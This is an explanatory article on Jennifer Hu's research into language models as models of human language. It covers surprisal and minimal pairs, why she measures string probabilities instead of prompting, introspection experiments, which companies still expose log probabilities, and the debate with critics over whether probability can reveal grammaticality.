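# Jennifer Hu on language models as cognitive models and how to evaluate them

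## What does Hu think language models can tell us about the human mind?

Jennifer Hu is a cognitive scientist at Johns Hopkins University who studies language in people and in language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. She wrote her doctoral dissertation at MIT on neural language models and human linguistic knowledge, under the cognitive scientist Roger Levy, and held a research fellowship at Harvard before moving to Johns Hopkins in 2025. In her papers, she examines how closely a model's handling of language resembles a person's and what kind of measurement could settle the question. She wrote nearly all of them with co-authors, who share credit for the claims.

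### The keys to the cabinet

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every word (or piece of a word) that could come next. After "The keys to the cabinet", for example, it assigns one probability to "are" and another to "is". Multiplying the probabilities of all the words in a sentence, each given the words before it, gives the sentence's *string probability*. This is tiny for almost any sentence of ordinary length, so researchers mostly compare the probabilities of different sentences.

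Psycholinguists, who study how people process language, usually convert a probability into *surprisal*, its negative logarithm:

surprisal(word | context) = −log₂ p(word | context)

Less expected words have higher surprisal. If a model gave "are" a probability of 1/4 and "is" a probability of 1/16 (invented figures), their surprisals would be 2 and 4 bits.

A *minimal pair* is two sentences with nearly the same meaning and a single difference that makes one grammatical and the other not. An example is "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" and the same sentence with "is" in place of "are". A model that has learned English agreement should give "are" a higher probability than "is", but a model that matched each verb to the nearest noun would do the opposite, because the singular noun "cabinet" comes right before the verb.

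A researcher can measure those two probabilities directly by reading them from the model's output layer. Another method is to write a *prompt*, a text that asks the model for a response, such as "What word is most likely to come next?" Hu and Levy (2023) found in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* that the two methods can disagree.

Either way, the researcher wants to learn about a *construct*, here the knowledge that verbs agree with their subjects. Researchers can observe a construct only through some task. Linguists make a related distinction between competence, the underlying knowledge, and performance, what a speaker does on a given occasion. A tired speaker who knows the agreement rule may still say "the keys to the cabinet is" and correct it a second later.

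### Three claims under one name

Researchers who call a language model a "cognitive model" can be making claims of different strengths. The weakest is that its outputs resemble human behaviour. For example, it assigns low probabilities to sentences that people reject, or high surprisal to words that people read slowly. A stronger claim is that its processing resembles human processing, so that the steps between input and output have some counterpart in the human mind.

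A claim about learning is a different kind of claim. If a model with no built-in grammar learns grammatical agreement from text, then text contains enough information for that sort of learner to learn it, even if the model's internal workings are nothing like a child's.

In *Language Models as Models of Language*, the philosopher Raphaël Millière (2024) divides the subject a little differently, into models of performance, competence and acquisition. His "acquisition" is the learning claim, but his "competence" is not the processing claim, because a theory of what speakers know can leave open how they use that knowledge from one moment to the next.

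Evidence for one claim isn't necessarily evidence for another. For example, a system could predict reading times well because it tracks word statistics that readers also track, without going through anything like a reader's steps. Hu's work provides evidence on all three claims, but most of it concerns outputs. Her 2020 grammar tests also bear on learning, and a 2025 study concerns processing.

### Grammar tests and reading times, 2020

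Hu, Gauthier and colleagues (2020), in *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models*, tested 20 combinations of model type and training-set size on 34 suites of English grammar tests. The agreement suites work like the cabinet example, but a model has to give "are" the higher probability after a plural subject and "is" the higher probability after a singular one, so a model that always prefers plural verbs fails. Every neural model scored above chance, which was about 25% overall. The type of model mattered more than the amount of training text, which ranged from 1 million to 42 million words of newswire.

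Hu and her co-authors wrote that such results put "lower bounds" on what a learner can acquire from strings of words alone. A model's success shows that the text was sufficient for some learner, but a failure shows very little, because a different learner might have succeeded. Two of the most striking successes are weaker evidence about learning from strings alone, because the models had additional help. One type of model matched plain sequence models trained on about 100 times as much text, but it had also received syntactic trees during training. A network with the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, did as well on 14 or 42 million words as the released GPT-2 did on over 100 times more. But it used the released model's vocabulary of word pieces, and its grammar scores fell sharply when the team trained it on whole words instead.

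In the companion study on reading, *On the Predictive Power of Neural Language Models*, Wilcox, Gauthier, Hu and colleagues (2020) first predicted eye-tracking data and self-paced reading times (readers press a key to reveal each word) from word length and word frequency. They then added each model's surprisals and measured how much the prediction improved. Reading time rose roughly linearly with surprisal, and models that predicted the next word more accurately also tended to predict reading times better.

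However, once the team controlled for accuracy at next-word prediction, a model's score on the 34 grammar suites had no significant relationship with its fit to reading times in any of the three datasets. Simple n-gram models, which count short word sequences, scored at about chance on the grammar tests but predicted reading times better than their poor next-word accuracy would suggest. So even when the claim is only about outputs, a model can look human on one test and not on the other.

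The link between accuracy and fit did not hold for bigger models. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025) contrasts the earlier pattern with later results from more powerful models, and points to memory capacities far beyond a reader's. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) favors the simple models that had done surprisingly well in 2020. In *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025) argue instead that the poor fit arose because earlier researchers had looked only at the final layer. Probabilities taken from the inner layers of large models fitted human data at least as well as those from small models. Early layers matched quick measures such as gaze duration, and later layers matched slower ones such as the N400, a brain response to unexpected words.

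### Chicago before Springfield

If the inner layers carry information about human readers, the obvious next step is to track how a model's answer forms across them. Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, did this with questions that have a tempting wrong answer. For example, many people asked for the capital of Illinois think of Chicago before Springfield.

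A forward pass is one run of an input through all of a model's layers, ending in probabilities for the next word. The team used the logit lens, which applies the model's final read-out step to an intermediate layer, as if the computation had stopped there. At each layer, they subtracted the log probability of the wrong answer, Chicago, from that of the correct answer, Springfield. The difference is positive when Springfield is more probable. They then built two measures from the curve of these differences across layers.

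*Change of mind* starts from the lowest point of the curve, m. If m is never below zero, the measure is zero. Otherwise it equals min(0, final difference) − m, the distance by which the correct answer recovers, counting no further than a tie. A curve that sinks to −3 and finishes at +2 scores 3, and one that sinks to −3 and finishes at −1 scores 2. *Time to decision* is the layer from which the correct answer stays ahead for good. (The printed formula takes the latest layer that qualifies, which would always be the final one whenever the model ends up right. The accompanying description makes the intention clear enough.)

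The study covered 18 text models from six families, with 124 million to 405 billion parameters, and two vision models. All the text models were base models, with no training to follow instructions. The tasks covered six domains: recalling capitals, recognising them from two options, sorting animals into categories, a gender-bias task, judging syllogisms, and recognising objects in distorted pictures. In the first five, some items had a strong competing answer and others did not. For example, a whale is a mammal but looks like a fish, so "fish" competes with the correct answer, while a salmon has no such competitor.

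Both measures were generally higher on the items with a competitor, except for change of mind in the gender-bias and syllogism tasks. The syllogism result is awkward because syllogisms are the closest thing in the set to deliberate reasoning. On the tricky capitals, one mid-sized model (OLMo-2 13B) showed the expected curve, with the wrong city ahead in the middle layers and the right one at the end. The smallest model had the wrong city ahead throughout, and the largest had the right one ahead throughout. Mid-sized models also scored higher on change of mind when there was no competitor, so the measure probably reflects something general about mid-sized models as well as the conflict it was meant to detect.

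To compare the models with people, the team recorded 56 participants typing capitals, including their pauses and backspaces, and 41 choosing between two cities. They took accuracy and response times from earlier studies, along with computer mouse paths from the animal task, which can bend toward the wrong category before reaching the right one. They fitted a regression that predicted each human measure from four properties of the model's final layer, including its uncertainty and its confidence in the correct answer. Then they added one layer-by-layer measure at a time and tested whether the prediction improved.

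In many cases it did, including for the vision models and when the baseline came from a middle layer. For many other combinations of model, measure and task, the layer-by-layer measures explained almost nothing, though Hu and colleagues say they did not expect every combination to work. Model size had no consistent effect. Larger models predicted people's behaviour better on syllogisms and on recognising capitals, but worse on animals.

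This is better evidence for the processing claim than a match between final answers, because the baseline already contained the final answers and the curves still added something. But the human data for capitals covered only the 42 items with a competitor, so that part of the study cannot show that people hesitate more on those than on the easy ones. Similar difficulty also does not require a similar mechanism. Illinois could be hard for both a person and a model because Chicago is mentioned so often in what people hear and read and in the model's training text, yet the two could resolve the difficulty in unrelated ways. The team allows for this. They call the work a "proof-of-concept" for "high-level alignment", do not match particular layers to particular moments of thought, and leave open whether a forward pass corresponds to one person or to the average of a population.

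### How far Hu commits herself

In a 2025 interview with the Kempner Institute, her employer at Harvard, Hu said she uses what is known about minds to understand models, and also works in the other direction, "using AI models to test new theories about how human ...". Discussing the forward-pass study, she said that if researchers can establish a tight link between what is hard for models and what is hard for people, "you can use the models to make new predictions" about people. In this approach, models are a source of hypotheses that researchers still have to test on people.

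The summary of Hu's talk "Can AI Show Us How Language Works?" on TEDxNewEngland's *Jennifer Hu* page promises "new insights into our own learning processes" from studying how AI learns language. This puts the learning claim more boldly, for a general audience, than her papers do, and they support a narrower version of it. Their tone is closer to the title of a 2023 Harvard talk listed in her CV, "Using artificial language models to test linguistic theories: Case studies and caveats".

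Hu and Levy wrote in 2023 that they did not intend to take a stance on whether language models are theories of human language. A year later, in a reply to critics of the models, *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) concluded that the models show "strong and human-like grammatical generalization capabilities". That conclusion is firm, but it concerns the models' outputs, specifically which sentences get the higher probability, so someone can accept it and stay neutral on whether the models are theories of human language. Neither paper, nor the 2025 study, asserts that a language model is a theory of the human language faculty.

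### Katzir's case against models as theories of language

Others have made that claim. The cognitive scientist Steven Piantadosi argued in 2023 that modern language models refute Noam Chomsky's approach to language, and the linguist Roni Katzir wrote a reply. Katzir doesn't object to studying models with the methods of cognitive science, but he rejects the idea that an engineering product has turned out to explain people. He thinks this is about as likely as a new drone happening to solve a puzzle about how birds fly.

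Katzir's main argument is that a theory of human language should learn what people learn from the same amount of text, and that the models do not. English speakers accept a sentence about someone "that Mary met yesterday and that John will talk to Ed about", but reject the version in which John talks to Ed "about his new idea". If one half of such a conjunction has a gap, the other half must have one too. ChatGPT picked the bad sentence. Katzir, Nur Lan and Emmanuel Chemla had also tested four models on this rule, and all four failed.

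These models are old, and a current one may well get the sentences right. Katzir anticipated this and held that success after more training on more data wouldn't affect his argument, because the question is what a learner can extract from the amount of language a child is exposed to. This is a fair point against arguments based on the abilities of very large models. It is weaker against experiments that limit the training text, and Millière reviews evidence that models learn hierarchical syntax even from amounts a child could plausibly encounter.

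Katzir also asks why the world's languages resemble each other. No known language has a word like "every" or "most" that would make "*gleeb* boys smoke" mean that boys outnumber smokers, though the verb "outnumber" easily expresses that idea. Linguists explain such gaps by innate biases, and Katzir sees nothing in a language model that would produce them. Hu's 2020 tests, all in English, do not address this argument.

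A further objection is that models cannot distinguish what is likely from what is grammatical. Katzir gave ChatGPT a sentence similar to the cabinet one, beginning "The little duck that met the horses with the blue spots yesterday", and asked it to choose "are" or "destroys" as the next word. It chose "are", which is the more common word but ungrammatical here. In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) accept that probability and grammaticality differ, but argue that minimal pairs can still reveal grammatical knowledge.

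Some linguists reject even the instrumental use. *Large language models are not about natural language* (2025) argues against Richard Futrell and Hu's frequent co-author Kyle Mahowald, who think language models can help explain linguistic structure, processing and learning. It reserves the word "model" for a theory of the underlying mechanism, such as Chomsky's, and holds that human language is a computational system that works in a fundamentally different way from language models. By that definition, good predictions of reading times or judgements matter little, and Hu's experiments could hardly change the paper's conclusion.

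Hu's most direct exchange with Katzir concerns competence and performance. People often misread "The mouse the cat the dog chased bit died" but work it out with more time, which suggests that they had the knowledge but ran short of working memory. Katzir holds that language models have no such gap, and that "when they fail it is their competence that is at fault". Hu and Levy reply that if anyone wants to draw the distinction for models, a model's string probabilities would naturally be its competence and its answers to prompts its performance. This weakens Katzir's use of ChatGPT's answers as evidence, since a model can answer a question about two sentences wrongly while its probabilities rank them correctly. But part of his contrast remains, because the reply doesn't show that models have anything like a human reader's memory limits.

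## Why does Hu measure probabilities instead of asking the model?

Katzir asked ChatGPT which of two sentences was better English and took its answer as evidence of what it had learned. In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy object that such a question tests two abilities together. The model must have learned the pattern (that "keys" takes "are", for example) and must also be able to report what the pattern implies for the sentence in the question. They call the reporting ability metalinguistic judgment, and a question that requires it a *metalinguistic prompt*. A wrong answer could mean that the model lacks one ability or the other.

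Suppose a model is given the words "The keys to the cabinet" and, separately, a question that quotes those words and asks what comes next. If the model reported its predictions perfectly, "are" would have the same probability in both cases, and so would "is". A real model might not do this, so Hu and Levy measured how much the two sets of probabilities differ.

Hu and Levy's two conditions differed in the text they gave the model, which was a bare sentence in one and a question about that sentence in the other. In both, they read probabilities from the output layer. When a prompt asked a yes-or-no question, they compared the probability of "Yes" with that of "No" instead of having the model write a reply.

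### Four tasks and three ways of asking

| Task | What the direct method measures | What the prompt asks | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word prediction | Probability of a sentence's true last word | Which word comes next? | 384 simple factual sentences and 222 news items |
| Word comparison | "arrow" against "interview" after "The archer released the" | Which of these two words is likelier? | 395 pairs |
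| Sentence judgment | "Every child has studied" against "Every child have studied" | Is this a good sentence? (asked of each one separately) | 735 pairs |
| Sentence comparison | The same as for sentence judgment | Which of these two sentences is better? | The same 735 pairs |

The news items were from March 2023, after the models were trained, so the models are unlikely to have memorised them. The sentence pairs came from Hu's 2020 grammar suites and from BLiMP, a large collection of minimal pairs.

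Each task had three kinds of prompt. In the word tasks, the simple question ended with the unfinished sentence, so the model could answer by continuing it. The instruction version was similar but began by telling the model it was a helpful writing assistant. The complex question quoted the sentence before asking about it, which put the most text between the sentence and the answer.

Three of the six models were versions of Flan-T5, a Google model trained to follow instructions, with 80 million to 3 billion parameters. The others were OpenAI's text-curie-001, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, of which only the first was a plain text predictor. Flan-T5 isn't designed to score a sentence from left to right, so Hu and Levy hid each word in turn and added up the log probabilities the model gave to the hidden words. They had to leave out ChatGPT and GPT-4, and so couldn't test the system Katzir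 had questioned, because OpenAI did not release token probabilities for its chat models.

Direct measurement nearly always scored best. The exceptions all came from the two word tasks. The smallest Flan-T5 predicted words best under the instruction prompt, and the largest Flan-T5 and the two davinci models each did relatively well on one task under the complex question. Hu and Levy also correlated the two kinds of measurement item by item. The correlations generally weakened as the task became less like word prediction and as the prompt became less like a bare sentence.

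Differences in scoring probably explain part of the gap in sentence judgment. The direct method only had to rank the two sentences, while the prompted model had to give "Yes" a higher probability than "No" for the good sentence and a lower one for the bad sentence. Suppose a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.9 for "Every child has studied" and 0.7 for "Every child have studied". These probabilities rank the pair correctly, but the model scores only 50% because it favours "Yes" for both sentences. Sentence comparison is fairer because the prompted model also has to choose between the two. On that task, prompted accuracy rose for every model that was above chance, but the direct method still scored higher.

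Hu and Levy don't think prompting is always worse than measuring probabilities. It suits open-ended responses, lets linguists without programming skills test models, and allows researchers to ask questions that would be hard to turn into a comparison of probabilities, such as which of two sentences is more plausible but less well formed. They conclude that a model's failure on a metalinguistic prompt is not conclusive evidence that it lacks a piece of linguistic knowledge. They also note that they tested only a few models and three kinds of prompt, and that their prompts included no worked examples, which might have improved the answers.

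### Katzir's objection

Hu and Levy would place a model's gap between competence and performance between its string probabilities and its answers to prompts. Katzir denies that models have any such gap. As Hu and Levy read him, a model's next-word probabilities follow entirely from its design, its weights and the preceding text, and the model computes them in full every time, without interference from anything comparable to tiredness or a crowded memory. When GPT-3.5 failed on a sentence with clauses nested inside one another, Katzir told it to think a bit longer, and it failed again. He concluded that more time and resources do not help a model.

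That demonstration is much less convincing now. Hu and Levy already pointed to evidence that models can correct errors if they write out their reasoning first or see worked examples, and current commercial models routinely reason before they answer. Katzir could reply that written reasoning is just more text, for which the model computes new probabilities, so these corrections don't show that the model had a hidden competence.

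That reply also raises a problem for Hu and Levy. The "Yes" that follows a question comes from the same output layer as the "are" that follows "The keys to the cabinet", so they need a reason to count only one of them as competence. Their best answer is probably that a model relies on its probabilities for ordinary sentences whenever it writes English, while a question about English adds a further task. This is a reasonable way to define the terms, but it doesn't identify two separate mechanisms. It also makes a prediction that research can test. If answers are performance, they should usually be less accurate than the probabilities, and should not be more accurate.

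### Can a model report its own probabilities?

People who judge a sentence are assumed to consult their own knowledge of the language. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested whether models do the same. They used 21 open models from the Llama, Qwen, OLMo and Mistral families, with 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters.

Song, Mahowald and Hu count a model as introspecting only to the extent that its answers predict its own probabilities better than they predict those of a nearly identical model. A match with its own probabilities isn't enough, because most models have learned roughly the same English, so model A's answers will also match model B's probabilities to some extent. The comparison model has to be nearly identical because a large difference between A and B could by itself make A's answers fit A better.

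For each minimal pair, they computed two preferences. The direct one is the difference in log probability between the sentences:

ΔDirect = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

For the prompted one, they asked the model to choose sentence 1 or 2, then asked again with the order reversed, and averaged:

ΔMeta = ½ [(log P("1" | p₁) − log P("2" | p₁)) + (log P("2" | p₂) − log P("1" | p₂))]

Here p₁ is the prompt that lists S₁ first, and p₂ is the prompt that lists it second. A bias toward answering "1" raises the first bracket and lowers the second by the same amount, so it cancels out. The team used eight wordings, and with three of them they asked about one sentence at a time. With some wordings, they asked the model which sentence it was more likely to produce, which is close to asking for its probabilities directly.

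The test set had 1,048 pairs, from BLiMP and from earlier collections of example sentences published in the journal *Linguistic Inquiry*. Every model beat chance under both methods, so none failed just because it couldn't follow the prompts. But the two methods agreed poorly on individual pairs, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.25. Kappa is 0 when two methods agree only as often as expected by chance, given how often each gives each answer, and 1 when they always agree. If, for illustration, both methods were right on 90% of pairs and their errors were unrelated, they would agree on 82% of pairs. With a kappa of 0.25, they would agree on only slightly more, 86.5%. So two methods can both score well and still make most of their errors on different pairs.

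The team looked for introspection in 294 pairs that had produced some disagreement. They correlated each model's prompted preferences with the direct preferences of every model, including its own. The correlation between a model's prompted preferences and its own direct preferences never exceeded 0.25. Similar models predicted each other somewhat better than dissimilar ones, so the answers did carry information about grammar. But once the team controlled for similarity, models predicted themselves no better than they predicted other models.

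The toughest comparison used versions of OLMo with 7 or 13 billion parameters, some of which differed only in the order of their training data. The preferences models gave when prompted correlated with those measured directly from probabilities at about 0.14 between different OLMo models and about 0.13 within a single model. In a second experiment, models had the simpler task of choosing between two possible last words for Wikipedia sentences, recent news, grammatical nonsense and random strings of words. The last two had no right answer, so a model's answer and its probabilities couldn't match just because both were correct. Again, no model had an advantage in predicting itself.

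This is fairly strong evidence about the smaller models. It is weaker for models with 70 billion parameters or more. The team found no introspection in those either, but had no near-identical copies to compare. Song, Mahowald and Hu acknowledge that a larger, closed model might do better.

### Large models do better when asked

In the same experiment, the results on the grammar pairs didn't fit the 2023 pattern. Models with fewer than 70 billion parameters scored better by direct measurement, but models at or above that size scored better when prompted, because prompted accuracy rose with size while direct accuracy changed little. The word task showed no such reversal because large models scored almost perfectly on the ordinary text with both methods.

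Song, Mahowald and Hu suggest that larger and newer models understand the prompts better and so can handle the extra demands of answering a question. (A later section covers Hu's work with Michael Frank on this *demand gap*.) Better understanding would explain why prompting caught up with probability comparisons, but not why it overtook them. Either prompting draws on something that the comparisons miss, or the comparisons have errors of their own. Both are plausible, since a large model may have been trained on a lot of explicit discussion of grammar, and a sentence's probability depends on much besides whether it is grammatical.

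The reversal fits poorly with Hu and Levy's account of competence, since performance is not supposed to exceed competence. It may be better to think of two partly separate bodies of knowledge, as with someone who has studied a foreign language from textbooks and can correct a sentence they would get wrong in conversation. Song, Mahowald and Hu come close to this view when they describe prompted knowledge as real but distinct from the knowledge a model uses to assign probabilities.

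The reversal also weakens the idea that prompting underestimates what models know. That idea was a fair summary of the 2023 results and still holds for small models, but on these grammar pairs the direct method gave large models the lower score. The claim that "prompting is not a substitute" still stands, because it never depended on which method scored higher. With a kappa of 0.25, a researcher cannot work out from a model's answers which sentences its probabilities favour, or work out its answers from the probabilities.

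### Introspection under other definitions

Comşa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, proposed a less demanding, "lightweight" definition of introspection, under which a model introspects if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped cause the description. In their example, a model wrote a sentence about elephants and then correctly judged from the sentence whether its temperature, a setting that controls how random its word choices are, was high or low.

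Song, Lederman and colleagues, including Hu, reply with an analogy in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025). Someone takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up. The person can now say correctly whether they have a fever, but only by reading an instrument that anyone else could read. The team argues that introspection requires *privileged self-access*, meaning that the process must give more reliable information about the system than any process an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

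They ran the temperature test on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two Gemini models, asking for factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game). The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. In a second study, models judging their own temperature did no better than models judging another model's. These results undermine the original example but provide little evidence about introspection in general, because no method beat chance, which left hardly any room for self-judgment to show an advantage. Temperature is also a poor test of introspection because the software applies it after the network has computed its probabilities, so the network can detect it only through the resulting words.

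A different test, *concept injection*, gave more positive results. Researchers add a pattern that represents a concept to a model's internal activity and ask whether the model notices anything. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models can, in some circumstances, answer accurately. Two of Hu's co-authors, Lederman and Mahowald, then repeated the test with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B (*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, 2026). At the most favourable layer, Qwen reported an injection in 54% of coherent trials and Llama in 32%, and neither did so in the few dozen trials without one. But neither model named the right concept more than 14% of the time at any layer, and about three quarters of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple".

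Some of the reports were spurious. Under one injection setting, Qwen also answered 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. It reported injected thoughts more often than that, so Lederman and Mahowald still conclude that it can detect that something unusual has happened, though it usually can't identify what.

They describe the 2025 grammar result as a failure by some smaller models, but that study also included Llama 3.1 405B, so size cannot be the whole explanation. Noticing a disturbance is also much less demanding than reporting which of two sentences is more probable, and a model that notices something and guesses "apple" would not help a linguist. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence on privileged access "mixed", which is fair as long as the two tasks are kept separate.

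*Latent Introspection* (2026) adds evidence for Hu's way of measuring. In its basic set-up, when the model was asked whether anyone had injected a concept, its most likely answer was always "no". But the answer probabilities shifted when a concept had been injected, which the reply alone would not have shown.

### The defence of prompting

Holtzman and Tan (2025) argue in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* that prompting is a behavioural science. They distinguish prompt engineering, the search for the wording that scores best, from prompt science, in which researchers vary prompts systematically to test a claim that could turn out false. One of their examples uses shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. By varying the prompts, researchers found that a model could decode these ciphers but had trouble encoding text with them, and that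 it did much better with shifts that are common online.

Holtzman and Tan mainly argue against the belief that serious research has to look at a model's internal workings, so they aren't answering Hu directly. Their definition of prompting includes reading output probabilities, which would make Hu and Levy's direct method a kind of prompting. They disagree with Hu about whether there is anything to measure apart from the prompt. They argue that a language model doesn't answer questions on its own, that only a model together with a prompt and a method of choosing words is a complete system, and that it is a mistake to treat the prompt as an obstacle to seeing the model "in isolation".

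This is persuasive when someone wants to know what a system will do for its users, because they will be asking it questions. It is less persuasive when the claim is that a model has not learned subject–verb agreement, because that claim covers every prompt, not just the one that failed. Holtzman and Tan hold that if a better prompt gets a better result, the system had that capability, so one bad result cannot rule a capability out. Hu and Levy also concluded this about metalinguistic prompts.

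### Which companies still release probabilities?

Hu and Levy's method needs access to a model's word probabilities, and companies can withdraw that access. In 2023, two days before a conference accepted their paper, OpenAI stopped providing the log probabilities of arbitrary words from gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. Hu and Levy warned of what researchers would lose.

Log probabilities are now hard to get from the leading commercial models. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, does not support them, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026). OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, tells programmers to remove requests for them whenever a model's reasoning is on. They are therefore unavailable for GPT-6.1 Sol, which cannot run without reasoning, but still available for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna with reasoning off. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, a page about using Claude with software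 written for OpenAI's models, lists the log-probability field as always empty.

In *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, Dong (2025) announced log probabilities for Gemini on Google's cloud platform, but Google has apparently since removed them from some newer models. In 2026 a developer reported in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that requests for log probabilities from previews of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro had begun to return an error. Another developer, J_Kvt, found that the feature still worked on the older Gemini 2.5 Flash (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*). Both are user reports, and neither covers Gemini 4.

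Even partial access may not be enough for Hu's purposes. The feature that Dong describes returns the probabilities of the word piece the model chose and its top alternatives. A researcher could use it to compare "are" with "is" if both were on the list, but not to get the probability of a whole sentence that the researcher had written. Reasoning adds another problem, because the probability of the next visible word then depends on the reasoning the model has just written. A researcher needs a model with public weights to run a test like the ones in 2023 and 2025.

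## Can probabilities show what a model knows about grammar?

In their experiments, Hu and Levy assumed that a model has learned a rule if it assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a minimal pair. A group of researchers in Catalonia and Berlin, who test models by questioning them, doubt this. Their dispute with Hu and her co-authors began with 80 English sentences.

### A bias toward "yes"

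Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, asked text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT whether sentences were grammatically correct in English. The sentences, half of which were correct, covered eight phenomena, including agreement, adjective order and centre embedding, in which one clause sits in the middle of another. Each model judged every sentence ten times.

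The models were right 57% of the time. They answered "yes" to three quarters of the questions (text-davinci-003 to 89%), so they did well on the grammatical sentences but no better than chance on the ungrammatical ones. On average, nearly two of a model's ten answers about a sentence differed from its majority answer. Eighty native speakers who answered the same question were much more accurate than the models on the ungrammatical sentences, and their answers became more consistent with repetition.

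Dentella and colleagues expected the objection that the models had misunderstood the question. They replied that if researchers can dismiss any test that works for people as unsuitable for models, nobody can ever show that models lack human-like language.

In 2024, Hu and colleagues tested the same material differently, pairing each sentence with another to form a minimal pair and comparing the probabilities that the two davinci models assigned to them. Accuracy was at or near 100% for every phenomenon except centre embedding. People had also done badly on centre embedding, with 47.1% correct. Readers can easily miss that a sentence like "The cake the boy the teacher praised was delicious" lacks a verb for the boy.

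The probabilities also tracked how often people accepted a sentence. The more surprising a sentence was relative to its partner, the fewer participants had called it grammatical, with correlations of −0.74 for text-davinci-002 and −0.67 for text-davinci-003. Some of the apparent human errors may have been disagreements about English. For example, 43% of participants accepted sentences like "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which the original study had coded as ungrammatical.

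Hu and colleagues then asked the models the question exactly as people had seen it, with an instruction to answer C for correct or N for not correct. The "yes" bias disappeared for every model except text-davinci-002. Both davinci models still scored near chance, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 scored higher than the human participants under the original coding.

Other evidence suggests that the poor answers of 2023 were due to limitations of those models. In *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models* (2025), GPT-4 typically rated grammatical sentences 4 or 5 and ungrammatical ones 1 or 2. It scored 83% in English on Katzir's rule about gaps in conjunctions, but only 29% on the Norwegian equivalent.

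### The demand for a threshold

The critics mainly objected to the change of test. In the original study, people had judged one sentence at a time, while Hu's models only had to rank two. In *Reply to Hu et al*, Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024) insisted on comparing "apples with apples". An English speaker can reject "I eated an apple" without seeing the correct version beside it, because a sentence either breaks a rule or doesn't. The critics argued in a longer paper that if a model needs the comparison, it already differs from people.

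They also argued that if surprisal reveals grammaticality, some threshold should separate the sentences, with the grammatical ones below it and the ungrammatical ones above. The best threshold they found in Hu's data classified only 60% of sentences correctly for text-davinci-002 and 58% for text-davinci-003, only slightly better than the 59% and 56% the same models had scored when answering questions.

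Leivada and colleagues also objected that fewer than half of Hu's test sentences came from the original study. Some new sentences were unavoidable, since each original one needed a partner to form a minimal pair. Another objection was that Hu's team had correlated human judgements with model probabilities, although Hu and Levy had warned that the two differ. Leivada and colleagues also criticised Hu's team for counting the reply "I will be meeting with John and Karen C" as a correct "C". This last criticism of the prompting result is fair, but it doesn't affect the minimal pairs.

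The missing threshold is a more serious problem. Hu and her co-authors had to explain why comparing probabilities within a pair of sentences could reveal grammatical knowledge, but the probability of a single sentence could not show whether it was grammatical.

### Messages and errors

In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, Hu and colleagues begin with how text comes about. A writer has a message, and either puts it into words according to the rules of the language or makes an error. The probability of a sentence s is then

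P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) · P(g | m) · P(m)

where the sum runs over every message m and over both values of g, which is 1 if the writer follows the grammar and 0 if not. P(m) is the probability that someone wants to express the message at all. P(g | m) is the probability of expressing that message with or without an error, and P(s | m, g) is the probability that the result is this particular sentence.

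In this theory, a "message" includes the choice of phrasing as well as the content, so "Sam gave presents to the children" and "Sam gave the children presents" express different messages. This lets the theory assign exactly one grammatical sentence to each message. An ungrammatical sentence has no message of its own and is most likely a slip in expressing a similar message.

If errors are rare, the sum reduces to two approximations:

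P(grammatical sentence) ≈ P(m)

P(ungrammatical partner) ≈ ε · A · P(m)

Here ε is the chance of an error, and A is a constant that depends on how many different errors were possible and how probable the neighbouring messages are. Both sentences' probabilities contain the factor P(m), so comparing them cancels it and leaves how much the error lowers the probability.

Suppose an error divides the probability by 1,000, and one message has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and another 10⁻¹⁰. These numbers are invented.

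| Sentence | Grammatical? | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The dog is asleep | Yes | 10⁻⁶ |
| The dog are asleep | No | 10⁻⁹ |
| The ombudsman is asleep | Yes | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| The ombudsman are asleep | No | 10⁻¹³ |

In each pair, the grammatical sentence is 1,000 times more probable than the ungrammatical one. But no single threshold separates the two grammatical sentences from the two ungrammatical ones, because any threshold low enough to accept the sentence about the sleeping ombudsman also accepts "The dog are asleep". A model with these probabilities would fail the critics' test even though it had learned agreement perfectly.

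GPT-2 similarly gives the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the grammatical "The moons emerge", presumably because people rarely write about several moons. An error can also lower a sentence's probability much less than in the invented example. In lecture slides, Futrell (2026) reports that GPT-2 assigns "The keys to the cabinets are rusty" only about 3.25 times the probability of the same sentence with "key". A modest difference between messages can outweigh an effect that small.

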